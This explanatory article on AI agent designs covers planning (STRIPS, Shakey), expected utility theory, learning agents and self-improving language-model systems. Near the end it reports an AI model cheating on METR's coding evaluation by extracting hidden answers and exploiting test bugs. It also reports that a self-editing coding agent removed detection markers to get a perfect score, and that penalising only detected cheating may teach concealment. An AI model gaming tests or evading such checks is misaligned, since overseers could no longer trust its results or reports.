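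Fikes and Nilsson gave STRIPS three tasks in a building with four rooms and a corridor. The initial model and operators were the same for each task, and only the goal formula differed.

| Goal | Steps in the plan | Nodes on the solution path | Nodes in the whole search | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light switch is on | 6 | 13 | 21 | 113 s |
| Three boxes are together | 4 | 9 | 9 | 66 s |
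| Robot is at a point in another room | 5 | 11 | 12 | 123 s |

A node is one subproblem that the program considered. The search wasted little effort, and the program spent most of its time proving theorems. The light switch is high on a wall, so the robot has to push a box underneath and stand on it. In the plan, the robot goes to the box, climbs on, climbs off, pushes the box to the switch, climbs on again and turns on the light. (The real robot could neither climb nor work a switch.) The first climb achieves nothing, but the plan still satisfies the goal, which doesn't cover wasted steps.

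### Rules underneath the plan

Shakey was only partly a goal-based agent. Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Shakey*, describe it as the first robot with layered control software. Each step of a STRIPS plan called up a small table of conditions and actions. The program scanned the table from the top, performed the action beside the first true condition, then started again. In the table for going through a door, the robot drove through if it was in front of an open door, lined itself up if it was only near one, and took a picture if it had no record of whether the door was open. If the door was closed, it reported failure, and otherwise it drove to a point near the door.

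This is a model-based reflex agent in the textbook's terms, since the conditions refer to a stored model of the world. The project's reports compared these routines to an animal's built-in abilities, such as walking and eating. STRIPS was useful because each table could achieve only one kind of result, and most tasks needed several results in the right order.

Another program, PLANEX, carried out the plans. Shakey's wheels slipped and its model contained mistakes, so its actions did not always have the planned results. After each step, PLANEX checked whether the goal was already true. If not, it checked whether the facts needed for the last step of the plan were true, then those for the step before it, and so on backwards. It resumed the plan at the first step it found whose required facts were all true, and if there was no such step, it asked for a new plan. This let it skip steps that had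 become unnecessary and repeat steps that had failed. In one experiment, a box blocked the door between the second and third rooms of the robot's route, and PLANEX sent the robot through a fourth room without needing a new plan.

### What search costs

An agent that chooses among b actions at every step has b^d possible sequences of d actions. With ten actions, that makes 10,000 sequences of four steps and 100 billion of eleven. Means-ends analysis avoids most of these sequences but doesn't remove the problem. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) ran STRIPS on each of five problems with and without a library of earlier plans, in an environment of seven rooms and eight doors. The program had generalised the earlier plans by replacing particular boxes and doors with variables.

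| Problem | Steps without stored plans | Nodes | Planning time (min:s) | Steps with stored plans | Nodes | Planning time (min:s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 2:05 | 4 | 10 | 2:05 |
| 3 | 5 | 22 | 5:52 | 5 | 14 | 5:18 |
| 2 | 6 | 33 | 8:14 | 6 | 9 | 2:22 |
| 4 | 7 | 51 | 12:26 | 6 | 9 | 3:00 |
| 5 | No plan found | – | – | 11 | 14 | 5:49 |

Without stored plans, finding a plan three steps longer took six times as long and produced a search tree five times as large. Four solved problems are too few to establish a growth rate, especially since the problems also differ in other ways. But the program could not solve the fifth problem until it could build the answer from two stored plans. A later series of eight problems ended with a plan of 19 steps.

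Like a condition-action rule, a stored plan saves search because the program did the reasoning earlier. It also has a similar drawback. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson warn that a system that keeps learning plans must also forget some, or it will have too many to handle.

Route-finding is an easier case. The Shakey team's A* algorithm adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance remaining, and explores the place with the lowest total first. If the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route, and according to Kuipers and colleagues it considers as few alternatives as possible. But A* needs a good estimate to be efficient, and for many problems nobody has one.

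The more basic limit of STRIPS was its assumptions about the world. In *STRIPS, a retrospective*, Fikes and Nilsson (1993) call the program extremely limited. STRIPS assumed that only one action could happen at a time, that actions were effectively instantaneous, and that nothing changed except through the planned actions. None of these assumptions holds for a taxi in traffic. It has to choose between actions whose results are uncertain, and a goal alone is often not enough to make that choice.

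### Two cases where goals fail

Many routes get a taxi to its destination, and they all satisfy the goal equally well, even though some are quicker, safer or cheaper than others. *Intelligent Agents* describes two kinds of cases in which goals are not enough. In the first, goals such as speed and safety conflict, and the agent can achieve only some of them. In the second, the agent has several goals and can't be certain of achieving any of them, so it has to weigh the chance of success against the importance of each goal.

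A utility-based agent handles both by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 2011 lecture, *Making Simple Decisions*, writes the expected utility of an action a, given the evidence e, as

EU(a | e) = Σ P(Result(a) = s′ | a, e) × U(s′), summing over all outcomes s′

and the agent performs the action for which this is highest. The probabilities come from the agent's world model and its belief about the current state. The earlier calculation of what it is worth to open one of the tiger's doors was an expected utility of this kind.

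Suppose a taxi can drive fast or slowly to an appointment. Arriving on time has a utility of 100, arriving late 40, and having an accident −10,000.

| | On time (100) | Late (40) | Accident (−10,000) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive fast | 0.95 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 95 + 1.96 − 10 = 86.96 |
| Drive slowly | 0.90 | 0.0999 | 0.0001 | 90 + 3.996 − 1 ≈ 93.00 |

The utility-based taxi drives slowly. A taxi that only maximises its chance of arriving on time drives fast, because that gives it a 0.95 chance, compared with 0.90 if it drives slowly. The on-time column already excludes accidents, so changing the goal to "on time and without an accident" leaves the probabilities and the taxi's choice the same.

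A taxi with a different goal, just to arrive, whether on time or late, does make the cautious choice, because driving slowly succeeds with probability 0.9999 and driving fast with 0.999. But this taxi would give up any amount of punctuality for the slightest gain in safety. If it could also crawl, with probabilities of 0.10 for arriving on time, 0.89999 for arriving late and 0.00001 for an accident, it would do so, though the expected utility of crawling is only about 45.90.

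The decision also depends on how bad an accident is. If its utility is −1,000 instead of −10,000, driving fast is worth 95.96 and driving slowly 93.90, so the utility-based taxi drives fast too. The two options are equally good when an accident has a utility of about −3,293. The three outcomes rank in the same order in every case, so their ranking alone isn't enough to choose a speed.

Russell and Song point out in their lecture *Rational Decisions* that a ranking is enough for an agent that judges each action by its worst possible result. Such an agent could not choose between the two ways of driving here, because both can end in an accident.

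The utility function also has to assign the right numbers. *Intelligent Agents* says that an agent which maximises its utility function is rational by the external performance measure if the function and the measure agree. Suppose an accident scores −10,000 on the passengers' measure, but the designer has entered −1,000 in the taxi's utility function. The taxi then drives fast, which is correct by its own function, but scores 86.96 on the passengers' measure when it could have scored 93.00.

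### A goal is a utility function with two values

Give every outcome that satisfies a goal a utility of 1 and every other outcome a utility of 0. The expected utility of an action is then

1 × P(goal) + 0 × P(not goal) = P(goal)

so maximising expected utility means maximising the chance of reaching the goal. Any other two numbers give the same choices as long as the higher one goes with the goal. The taxi that drives fast because it only counts punctuality is therefore a utility-based agent of a simple kind, one that gives lateness and accidents the same value.

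Conversely, the 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* remarks that a set of goals can sometimes replace a utility function and lead to identical decisions, but it gives no example. In the taxi example, with an accident valued at −10,000 and only two ways to drive, the goal of arriving at all leads to the same choice as the full utility function. Once the taxi can also crawl, they lead to different choices. The goal can therefore replace the utility function for a particular set of options, and a designer who relies on this has to check it again when the options change.

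A goal can be more practical than a utility function. According to the 1995 chapter, an agent with a goal can act as soon as it finds an action that satisfies it, while a utility-based agent may have to compare several courses of action to find the best. The later editions' diagram of a utility-based agent therefore understates the work involved. The agent still has to track its environment and predict the results of its actions, and according to *Intelligent Agents*, perfect rationality usually requires too much computation to achieve.

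### Why one number per outcome?

An agent can evaluate an action by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. It could instead compare worst cases, or give large losses extra weight. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that justifies the first method, provided that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions. Under the same conditions, the theorem also shows that a single number can express everything the agent cares about.

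The theorem concerns preferences between lotteries. A lottery [p, A; 1 − p, B] gives outcome A with probability p and outcome B otherwise, and driving fast is a lottery with three outcomes. The lecture slides *Rational decisions* and *Making Simple Decisions* between them list six conditions:

- **Orderability.** Given any A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
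- **Continuity.** If it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between B for certain and the lottery [p, A; 1 − p, C].
- **Substitutability.** If it is indifferent between A and B, it is also indifferent between two lotteries that differ only in having B in place of A.
- **Monotonicity.** If it prefers A to B, then between two lotteries over A and B it prefers the one with the higher chance of A.
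- **Decomposability.** It treats a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as equivalent to the single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

If all six hold, there is a utility function U such that the agent prefers A to B exactly when U(A) is greater than U(B), and the utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities:

U([p₁, S₁; … ; pₙ, Sₙ]) = Σ pᵢ U(Sᵢ)

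The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point. Multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, doesn't change any decision.

We can construct the utility function almost directly from the conditions. The best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets utility 0. Continuity implies that any outcome in between is as good as some lottery over the best and the worst, and its utility is the probability of the best outcome in that lottery. For the taxi, arriving late is as good as a lottery with a 0.99406 probability of arriving on time and a 0.00594 probability of an accident, so arriving late has a utility of 0.99406.

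Now take a lottery with several outcomes. Substitutability allows each outcome to be replaced by its equivalent lottery over the best and the worst, and decomposability turns the result into one simple lottery. For driving fast, the total chance of the best outcome is

0.95 + 0.049 × 0.99406 ≈ 0.9987

and for driving slowly it is

0.90 + 0.0999 × 0.99406 ≈ 0.9993

The agent prefers to drive slowly, by monotonicity. Each total is the expected utility on the new scale, so the agent is maximising expected utility. It does so because any other choice would be inconsistent with the conditions.

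The construction also shows how much risk the taxi in the example would accept. With the utility of an accident set at −10,000, which may look like a severe penalty, the taxi would accept any risk of an accident below about 1 in 168 if the alternative were certain lateness. At −1,000, it would accept a risk of up to about 1 in 18. If the designer finds either risk shocking, the utilities that produce it are wrong.

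Whether a rational agent must meet all six conditions is debatable. The usual defence of transitivity is that an agent with intransitive preferences can lose money for nothing. If it prefers the bridge route to the tunnel, the tunnel to the motorway and the motorway to the bridge route, it will pay a little for each swap and end up with its original route.

The continuity axiom is easier to doubt. Someone who believes that being on time is never worth any risk of a fatal accident, however small, violates it without seeming confused. But people who believe this rarely act on it, because almost everyone who drives to an appointment accepts some risk of dying on the way.

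Decomposability rules out liking a gamble for its own sake. The slides in *Making Simple Decisions* call this "no fun in gambling". An agent that enjoys suspense can still satisfy the condition if the descriptions of its outcomes include the suspense, but the condition rules out less as more such feelings are included.

### Behaving as if

The theorem starts from the agent's preferences and does not specify its program, so *Intelligent Agents* says that any rational agent must behave as if it had a utility function whose expected value it tries to maximise. The chapter treats agents with an explicit utility function separately because they store the function and consult it when choosing. It also emphasises that an agent can be rational without an explicit utility function, and gives the three-rule vacuum cleaner as an example.

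An explicit utility function lets a designer change an agent's behaviour without changing the code that makes its decisions. Suppose each move of the vacuum cleaner now loses a point. In a utility-based program with memory, the designer subtracts the point in the utility function, and the agent then stands still once both squares are clean. The three-rule program has no number to change, so the designer has to rewrite its rules. Similarly, changing −10,000 to −1,000 in the utility-based taxi makes it drive fast instead of slowly.

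More generally, *Intelligent Agents* explains that an explicit utility function lets a programmer write a single algorithm for maximising expected utility that works for any such function. The definition of rationality alone identifies the agent functions with the highest expected performance, but gives the programmer little idea what to write.

An outside observer knows less about an agent's utility function than its programmer does. According to the slides in *Making Simple Decisions*, a utility function can be constructed by observing the agent's preferences, and researchers have applied that idea to language models. But someone who sees the taxi drive slowly once, and knows the probabilities and the other two utilities, can infer only that the utility of an accident is below about −3,293. More choices between suitable lotteries would narrow the range, but most agents meet only a few of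 the lotteries that the theorem covers, and some philosophers argue that any behaviour fits some utility function. Even a precise estimate wouldn't show whether the taxi's program stores a utility function.

The same ambiguity affects the word "goal". The 1995 version of *Intelligent Agents* lists goals for every kind of agent, including a part-picking robot whose goal is to place parts in the correct bins. According to a footnote, the agent need not represent these goals internally, because they only describe the measure by which an outsider judges the design. The third edition's table labels that column "performance measure" instead, so "goal" can refer to something the program stores. The three-rule vacuum cleaner has the goal of a clean floor only in the older usage, since it stores no goal.

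## How does a learning agent improve itself?

In the designs described so far, a designer supplies the rules, the world model, the goals and the utility function. A learning agent works out some of these from experience. In 1950 Alan Turing estimated how much work it would take to program an intelligent machine by hand and concluded, "Some more expeditious method seems desirable." He proposed building machines that could learn and then teaching them.

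Learning also lets an agent cope when its designer's assumptions are wrong. *Intelligent Agents* uses the sphex wasp to illustrate the problem. The wasp drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check that all is well, then drags the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again. It repeats this even after dozens of interruptions, because it can't learn that its plan is failing.

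The chapter divides a learning agent into four parts:

- The performance element takes in percepts and chooses actions. Any of the four designs can fill this role.
- The critic judges how well the agent is doing by a fixed performance standard.
- The learning element uses the critic's feedback to change the performance element.
- The problem generator suggests actions that may teach the agent something new, even if they look worse than the best action it knows.

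An agent needs a critic because percepts alone don't indicate success. A chess program may perceive that it has checkmated its opponent, but it also needs a standard that defines checkmate as good.

In the chapter's taxi example, the performance element makes a quick left turn across three lanes of traffic, and the critic detects other drivers swearing. The learning element then adds a rule to the performance element that the turn was a bad action, so the taxi drives differently at the next similar junction. The problem generator might suggest trying out the brakes on different road surfaces.

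This case is easy because the other drivers react immediately. If the only feedback is a missing tip at the end of the trip, the agent has to work out which of many manoeuvres caused it. AI researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

### From six components to four

The textbook's diagram is based on an encyclopedia article, *Models of Learning Systems* (Buchanan and colleagues, 1978). The article describes learning programs from control theory, pattern recognition and AI in terms of six components, to give the three fields a common language. *A Model for Learning Systems* (Smith, Mitchell and colleagues, 1977) had already presented the same six components.

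Three of the six parts are the performance element, the critic and the learning element. The fourth, an "instance selector", chooses the examples the system learns from; the textbook has a problem generator instead. The other two have no box in the textbook's diagram. One is a "blackboard", a shared store through which the parts communicate. The other is a "world model", the fixed framework within which the system works, including the rules of the game, the form that learned information can take, and the performance standard. This is different from a model that predicts the results of actions.

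The 1978 critic also has a larger role. It always evaluates performance, and it may locate the cause of an error and recommend a repair. Buchanan and colleagues give the example of Donald Waterman's poker program, whose performance element is a list of condition-action rules. After a bad bet, the critic identifies the features of the game that should have determined the bet and supplies the bet the program should have made. The learning element then inserts a new rule before the one that caused the mistake. Because the program uses the first rule that matches, the new rule applies instead in similar situations.

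In *Machine Learning*, Mitchell (1997) defines learning as improving at a task through experience, as judged by a performance measure. His main example is a program that learns checkers. According to the study-guide publisher SuperSummary, the program's four modules are a performance system, a critic, a generalizer and an experiment generator. The generalizer fits an evaluation function to examples that the critic extracts from finished games, and the experiment generator proposes new games.

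### Samuel's checkers program

The choice of checkers goes back to Arthur Samuel, who described his learning program for the IBM 704 computer in 1959. Its performance element was a search that looked ahead, usually at least three moves, and scored the positions the program could reach. Each score was a weighted sum of terms that measured features of the board. The program chose its move on the assumption that its opponent would always try to minimise the score.

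After each move, the program saved the score of the position. On its next turn it looked ahead again and compared the new result with the saved score. Samuel called the difference delta. If the saved score was 3 and the later search gave 5, delta was +2, so the program had probably undervalued the earlier position. The terms that had contributed positively to the saved score should then have had more weight, and those that had contributed negatively should have had less.

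The learning element made these changes indirectly, by recording how well the sign of each term agreed with the sign of delta and deriving the weights from these correlations. A term with a correlation 3.5 times smaller than another's received a weight eight times smaller. The learning element also replaced terms. The program used only 16 of the 38 available terms at once, and after each move it marked whichever of the 16 had the lowest correlation. A term with eight marks went to the back of the reserve list, and the term at the front took its place.

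In an initial series of 28 games, the program discarded and replaced 29 different terms. At least 20 terms had the largest weight at some time, and two of them later regained it with their signs reversed, so the program's method of evaluating positions was still far from settled. Samuel nevertheless concluded from his experiments that a computer could learn, in eight to ten hours of play, to beat its programmer.

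The problem generator is the hardest part to find in Samuel's checkers program. The program played against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta, and only Alpha learned during a game. If Alpha won, Beta received a copy of Alpha's scoring system. Samuel supplied the variety himself by making Beta play each of the seven possible opening moves twice in the first 14 games of the test series.

| Job | Buchanan and colleagues | Mitchell | *Intelligent Agents* | Samuel's program |
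|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose actions | Performance element | Performance system | Performance element | Look-ahead search and scoring |
| Judge the results | Critic | Critic | Critic | Comparison of saved and later scores |
| Make changes | Learning element | Generalizer | Learning element | New weights and terms |
| Supply experience | Instance selector | Experiment generator | Problem generator | Self-play, with openings set by Samuel |

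### What can learning change?

According to *Intelligent Agents*, the learning element can change any of the information in the diagrams of the four designs.

| Information | What a taxi might learn | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Don't turn left across three lanes | Angry drivers, which the standard counts as bad |
| World model | How quickly it stops on a wet road | Measured deceleration |
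| Goals | "The station" usually means the north entrance | Passengers' corrections |
| Utility function | Rough driving has a negative value | Missing tips, which the standard counts as a loss |

Learning a world model is different because it doesn't require the external performance standard. The agent can compare its prediction with what happens. Suppose the taxi's model predicts that a certain pressure on the brakes slows it by 6 metres per second every second, and on a wet road the true figure is 4. A simple learning rule moves the estimate halfway towards each observation:

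6 → 5 → 4.5 → 4.25 → …

At 15 metres per second, the original estimate implies a stopping distance of about 19 metres, and the true figure implies 28. A taxi that plans with the corrected model will start braking earlier whenever the road is wet. A taxi that learned only rules might have to learn this separately for junctions, crossings and queues.

The performance standard must mark the missing tips as a loss before the taxi can learn from them that violent manoeuvres lower its utility. *Intelligent Agents* compares such built-in standards to pain and hunger in animals.

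### Two kinds of critic

The word "critic" has another meaning in reinforcement learning. In an actor-critic method, the actor is a learned policy and the critic is a learned estimate, V(s), of how much reward that policy will earn from state s onwards. After each step the program calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state and γ is the discount factor. A positive δ means that things went better than expected. The program then raises V(s) a little and makes the actor more likely to repeat the action.

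Suppose a taxi is at the market and its program estimates that the rest of the trip will earn 8 points. The taxi takes a side street, loses 1 point for the time spent, and reaches a place from which the program estimates 10 more. Without discounting, the error is δ = −1 + 10 − 8 = 1. If the program adds a tenth of this error to its estimate, V(market) rises to 8.1, and the actor becomes more likely to choose the side street. But the estimate of 10 may be too high, perhaps because of roadworks further on. In that case the change to the actor was a mistake, which only the rewards on later trips can correct.

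The textbook's critic corresponds more closely to whatever supplies r. The learned V(s) is one of the things that the agent improves.

Samuel's program had both. Sutton (1988) calls it the earliest and best-known use of a temporal-difference method, which uses a later prediction to correct an earlier one. Samuel saw a logical problem in having the scoring formula he was trying to improve as his only measure of performance. He relied on look-ahead because a score calculated further into the game depends less on the formula's quality.

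Consistent scores aren't enough, however, because a formula that gave every position the same score would make every delta zero and leave the program nothing to learn. Samuel's program had a fixed reference point because it calculated the advantage in pieces separately and could not change that term. Samuel warned that if the experimenter reversed that term's sign, the program would play, and get better at, "give-away" checkers, in which a player tries to lose pieces.

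### Why try a route that looks worse?

Suppose a taxi can reach the airport by a tunnel or a bridge. The tunnel gets it there on time on 60% of trips and the bridge on 80%, but the taxi starts without these figures. It tries each route once, then always takes the one with the higher on-time rate so far.

| Tunnel | Bridge | Probability | What the taxi does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Fails | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | Always takes the tunnel |
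| Fails | Succeeds | 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 | Always takes the bridge |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | Compares further, since the averages are equal |
| Fails | Fails | 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 | Keeps to whichever route succeeds first |

In the first row, the bridge's average is 0. The tunnel's average can fall, but after one success it can never reach 0, so the taxi never drives over the bridge again. It succeeds on about 600 of every 1,000 trips when it could have succeeded on 800. More experience doesn't help because all of it comes from the tunnel.

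The risk is also higher than 0.12. If both routes fail and the taxi breaks ties with a coin flip, the tunnel is the first to succeed with probability 3/7, which adds 0.034. The taxi can also settle on the tunnel when both routes succeed at first but the bridge then has a run of failures.

Occasional random choices fix this. Suppose the taxi picks a route by coin flip on 10% of trips and takes the route with the better average on the rest. It then tries the bridge about once in 20 trips, even when the bridge looks worse. If the tunnel's average has settled near 0.6, two successes in a row bring the bridge's record to two out of three, and the taxi switches to the bridge. Those two tries take about 40 trips. The probability that both succeed is 0.64, and if either fails, the taxi keeps trying the bridge occasionally.

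Once the averages are roughly right, the taxi takes the bridge on 95% of trips and succeeds on

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.79

of them. Exploration therefore loses it about 10 successes per 1,000 trips, plus whatever it loses while the averages settle. The taxi that never explores loses 200 per 1,000 if it gets stuck, or at least 31 on average given the probabilities above. A designer can reduce the lasting loss by making random choices rarer over time.

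Samuel's program could get similarly stuck at a scoring formula that no small change would improve. When Alpha had lost to Beta an arbitrarily chosen number of times, usually three, the program set the weight of the formula's leading term to zero and continued its search from there.

Random choice is a crude problem generator. Buchanan and colleagues call an instance selector sophisticated only if it responds to what the performance element currently does badly. One of their examples is Patrick Winston's program, which learned to recognise arches built from blocks by studying real arches and "near misses", such as two posts with a fallen lintel, that differed from an arch in only a few essential ways. Targeted experiments also matter when mistakes are dangerous. A taxi can choose between two routes at random, but choosing its steering angle at random isn't safe.

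### Why the standard belongs outside the agent

*Intelligent Agents* says that the performance standard must be fixed, and that we should think of it as outside the agent, because the agent must not change it to fit its own behaviour. If the taxi's learning element could edit the standard, the quickest way to improve its feedback would be to stop counting missing tips as a loss, which would not change its driving. The chapter raises the same objection to judging an agent by its own opinion of its performance, since the agent could then achieve perfect rationality by deluding itself. It compares this to "sour grapes", as when people decide they never wanted the Nobel Prize they failed to win.

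Even a fixed external standard can be the wrong one. The vacuum cleaner that dumps out dirt and collects it again scores well without changing its standard, because the standard measures only how much dirt it collects.

A case from June 2026 shows how much such behaviour can affect a measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that it completes half the time. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

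METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its intermediate submissions also included exploits that revealed information about a task's hidden tests.

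| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

The model's attempts are the same in every row. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relies on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend for its view that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also says that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

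METR was measuring a finished model, so no learning element was using these scores. But if a developer trained a model on the same kind of score and missed the exploits, the critic would reward them and the learning element would make them more common. Training that penalises only the cheating a monitor detects may also teach a model to hide it. METR says it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which reduces the pressure to conceal intentions there.

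### The four parts in language-model systems

When a developer trains a language model by reinforcement learning, the model that writes the answers is the performance element. The critic may be a program that checks the answers, or a second model trained to predict human ratings. The learning element is the training algorithm, which adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer's choice of tasks and random sampling together serve as the problem generator, with sampling making the model try different answers to the same task.

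A language-model agent arranges these parts differently. It runs a language model in a loop with tools and feeds each result back as input for the next step. Two systems from 2023 showed that such an agent could improve without changing the model's weights. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Cassano and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task, received an evaluation, and wrote a short note about what had gone wrong. The note became part of its input on the next attempt. The agent solved 91% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone.

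The agent judged its programs with tests it had written itself, so its standard was not fully external. This worked well on HumanEval, where the tests rarely passed a wrong program. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the tests passed wrong programs much more often, and the agent scored 77%, below GPT-4's 80%. Reflexion also lacks a problem generator, since it only repeats the task it was given.

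*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a problem generator that played the computer game Minecraft. GPT-4 proposed tasks suited to the system's current situation and skills, wrote a program for each task and judged whether it had worked. Successful programs went into a library for later use. The system found 3.3 times as many different items as earlier systems. That number fell by 93% when the researchers replaced its choice of tasks with a random sequence, and by 73% when they removed the step that judged success.

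Such agents learn in the textbook's sense if the performance element includes their stored notes and programs, which the learning element changes, but not if it is only the language model, which stays the same. Buchanan and colleagues would count these agents as learning systems, because they define a learning system as one that uses information from one interaction with its environment to do better in later ones. They even include databases, which alter stored assertions, alongside systems that alter parameters or structures.

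But a note can also be ordinary internal state, like the vacuum cleaner's entry "A clean", which records the current condition of one square. A note that a certain door needs a harder push is closer to learning, because it improves the agent's world model for future tasks. A language-model agent may keep both kinds of note in the same file, and the textbook's diagrams give no clear rule for separating them.

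### Systems that write their own tasks or code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fits the diagram much better. A single language model proposes programming tasks and solves them, and training changes its weights. The model writes a short program and an input, and a separate code executor runs the program to find the output. The system uses these to build three kinds of tasks: predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that matches a set of examples. The executor checks the solutions.

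The solver earns a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The proposer's reward depends on p, the share of attempts at its task that succeed:

reward = 1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1

A task that the solver completes on two of eight attempts gives the proposer a reward of 0.75, while a task that it always or never completes gives no reward. The problem generator therefore learns to set tasks that are difficult but possible. For a model with 7 billion weights, the average score on a group of coding and mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.2 to 50.4. This training used no tasks written by people, though the model had already learned from much human text and code. Because the method relies on the executor, it only works for tasks whose answers a program can check.

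In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) had a language model do part of the learning element's job. The model reads a passage and writes its own training material about it, and an ordinary training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights. Without access to the passage, the updated model answered 47.0% of questions about it correctly, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. Repeated updates made the model forget some of what it had learned earlier.

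In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let a coding agent rewrite the program around its language model, including its tools and workflow. The weights again stay fixed. Each new version attempts a set of coding tasks and joins an archive if it still works, and later versions can descend from any member of the archive. This is a form of exploration, because a version that scores worse than its parent may still lead to a better one. The best agent's score on tasks from the SWE-bench benchmark rose from 20% to 50%.

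The learning element and the performance element are nearly the same program here, since the agent that solves the coding tasks also edits its own code. The standard, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stay outside that program, much as Buchanan and colleagues put the standard in a framework that the learning system can't alter. This separation failed in another experiment, in which the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. The scoring program detected false claims by looking for special markers in the agent's logs, and one version of the agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

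## Is each design better than the one before it?

The lecture slides for *Intelligent Agents* list the four designs "in order of increasing generality", but only the step from simple reflex agents to reflex agents with state makes new behaviour possible. For example, an agent without memory can't count the tiger's sounds. An agent with enough memory can work like the table-driven agent, which can implement any agent function, including a planner's. The advantage of adding a goal or a utility function is that the program can be smaller, or easier to write and change.

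An agent with a more general design can also perform only slightly better than a simpler one. The slides include a program for a vacuum cleaner that counts the steps since it last sucked up dirt in each square. It leaves a clean square only if the count for the other square is above three. In the earlier run of 1,000 steps, where each move loses a point, this agent pauses twice. But the counts keep rising because there is no more dirt to reset them, and from the seventh step onwards it moves at every step. It scores 1,002 points, compared with 1,000 for the three rules without memory and 1,997 for the agent that remembers which squares are clean.

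### Turning plans into rules

A designer can work out a planner's choices in advance and store them as rules. For example, an agent's goal might be to stack three blocks on a table, with A on B and B on C. The agent sees the whole arrangement and can move any clear block (one with nothing on top) onto the table or onto another clear block.

There are 13 possible arrangements: one with every block on the table, six with one pair stacked, and six towers. The designer runs a planner from each arrangement and keeps only the first move of the shortest plan.

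| First move | Number of arrangements |
|---|---|
| None, because the tower is finished | 1 |
| Put A on B | 1 |
| Put B on C | 2 |
| Put the top block of the stack on the table | 9 |

Four rules, tried in order, can replace the 13 entries:

1. If the tower is finished, stop.
2. If B is on C, C is on the table, and A and B are clear, put A on B.
3. If C is on the table, and B and C are clear, put B on C.
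4. Otherwise, put the top block of the stack on the table.

A simple reflex agent with these rules makes the same moves as the planner from every arrangement, even if someone knocks the blocks over halfway through. The two programs implement the same agent function, but the reflex agent stores no goal, has no model and does no search. If somebody wants the tower in a different order, the designer has to run the planner again.

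### The dispute over universal plans

*Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposed that a planner should produce such rules automatically. Unlike STRIPS, which plans from one initial state, Schoppers's planner received only a goal, so it had to specify a reaction for every situation it anticipated. The result, which he called a universal plan, covers every classical plan for the goal, and the environment's behaviour determines which part the robot carries out.

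Two years later, Ginsberg argued in *Universal Planning* that such plans would usually be far too large. A robot with n on-off sensors faces 2^n situations if every combination of readings is possible. If its only decision in each situation is whether to act, there are 2^(2^n) different universal plans.

Ginsberg compared this with the number of circuits that could store a plan. A circuit has g gates, each with two inputs and one of 16 types. Every gate input, and the circuit's one output, connects to one of the g gates or n sensors. There are therefore at most

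16^g × (g + n)^(2g + 1)

circuits of that size. With ten sensors there are 2^1024 universal plans, or about 10^308, and circuits of up to 31 gates can cover fewer than one in 10^168 of them. Setting the number of circuits equal to the number of plans shows roughly how many gates a typical plan needs.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates for a typical plan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 31,000 |
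| 30 | 1.07 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 15 billion |

Accepting slightly inaccurate actions doesn't help much, because the table already assumes the simplest possible decision. Ginsberg gives the example of stacking nine labelled blocks to spell "fruitcake". The blocks can form 362,880 different nine-block towers, and about 4.6 million arrangements in all.

Schoppers argued for universal plans with a story about a baby who keeps moving the blocks. Ginsberg replies that a person whose block the baby has moved twice would try something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom. The right choice depends on many details, such as whether the baby is the person's own. Ginsberg does not object to preparing for every reasonably likely situation, as long as the agent can plan again when something else happens.

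### Why a small rule set can be enough

Ginsberg acknowledged that his gate count might seem to show that planning is impossible too, since a computer running a planner is also a collection of gates. He replied that people evidently solve such problems by figuring out what to do, and that a machine could copy their methods as long as the environment behaves predictably.

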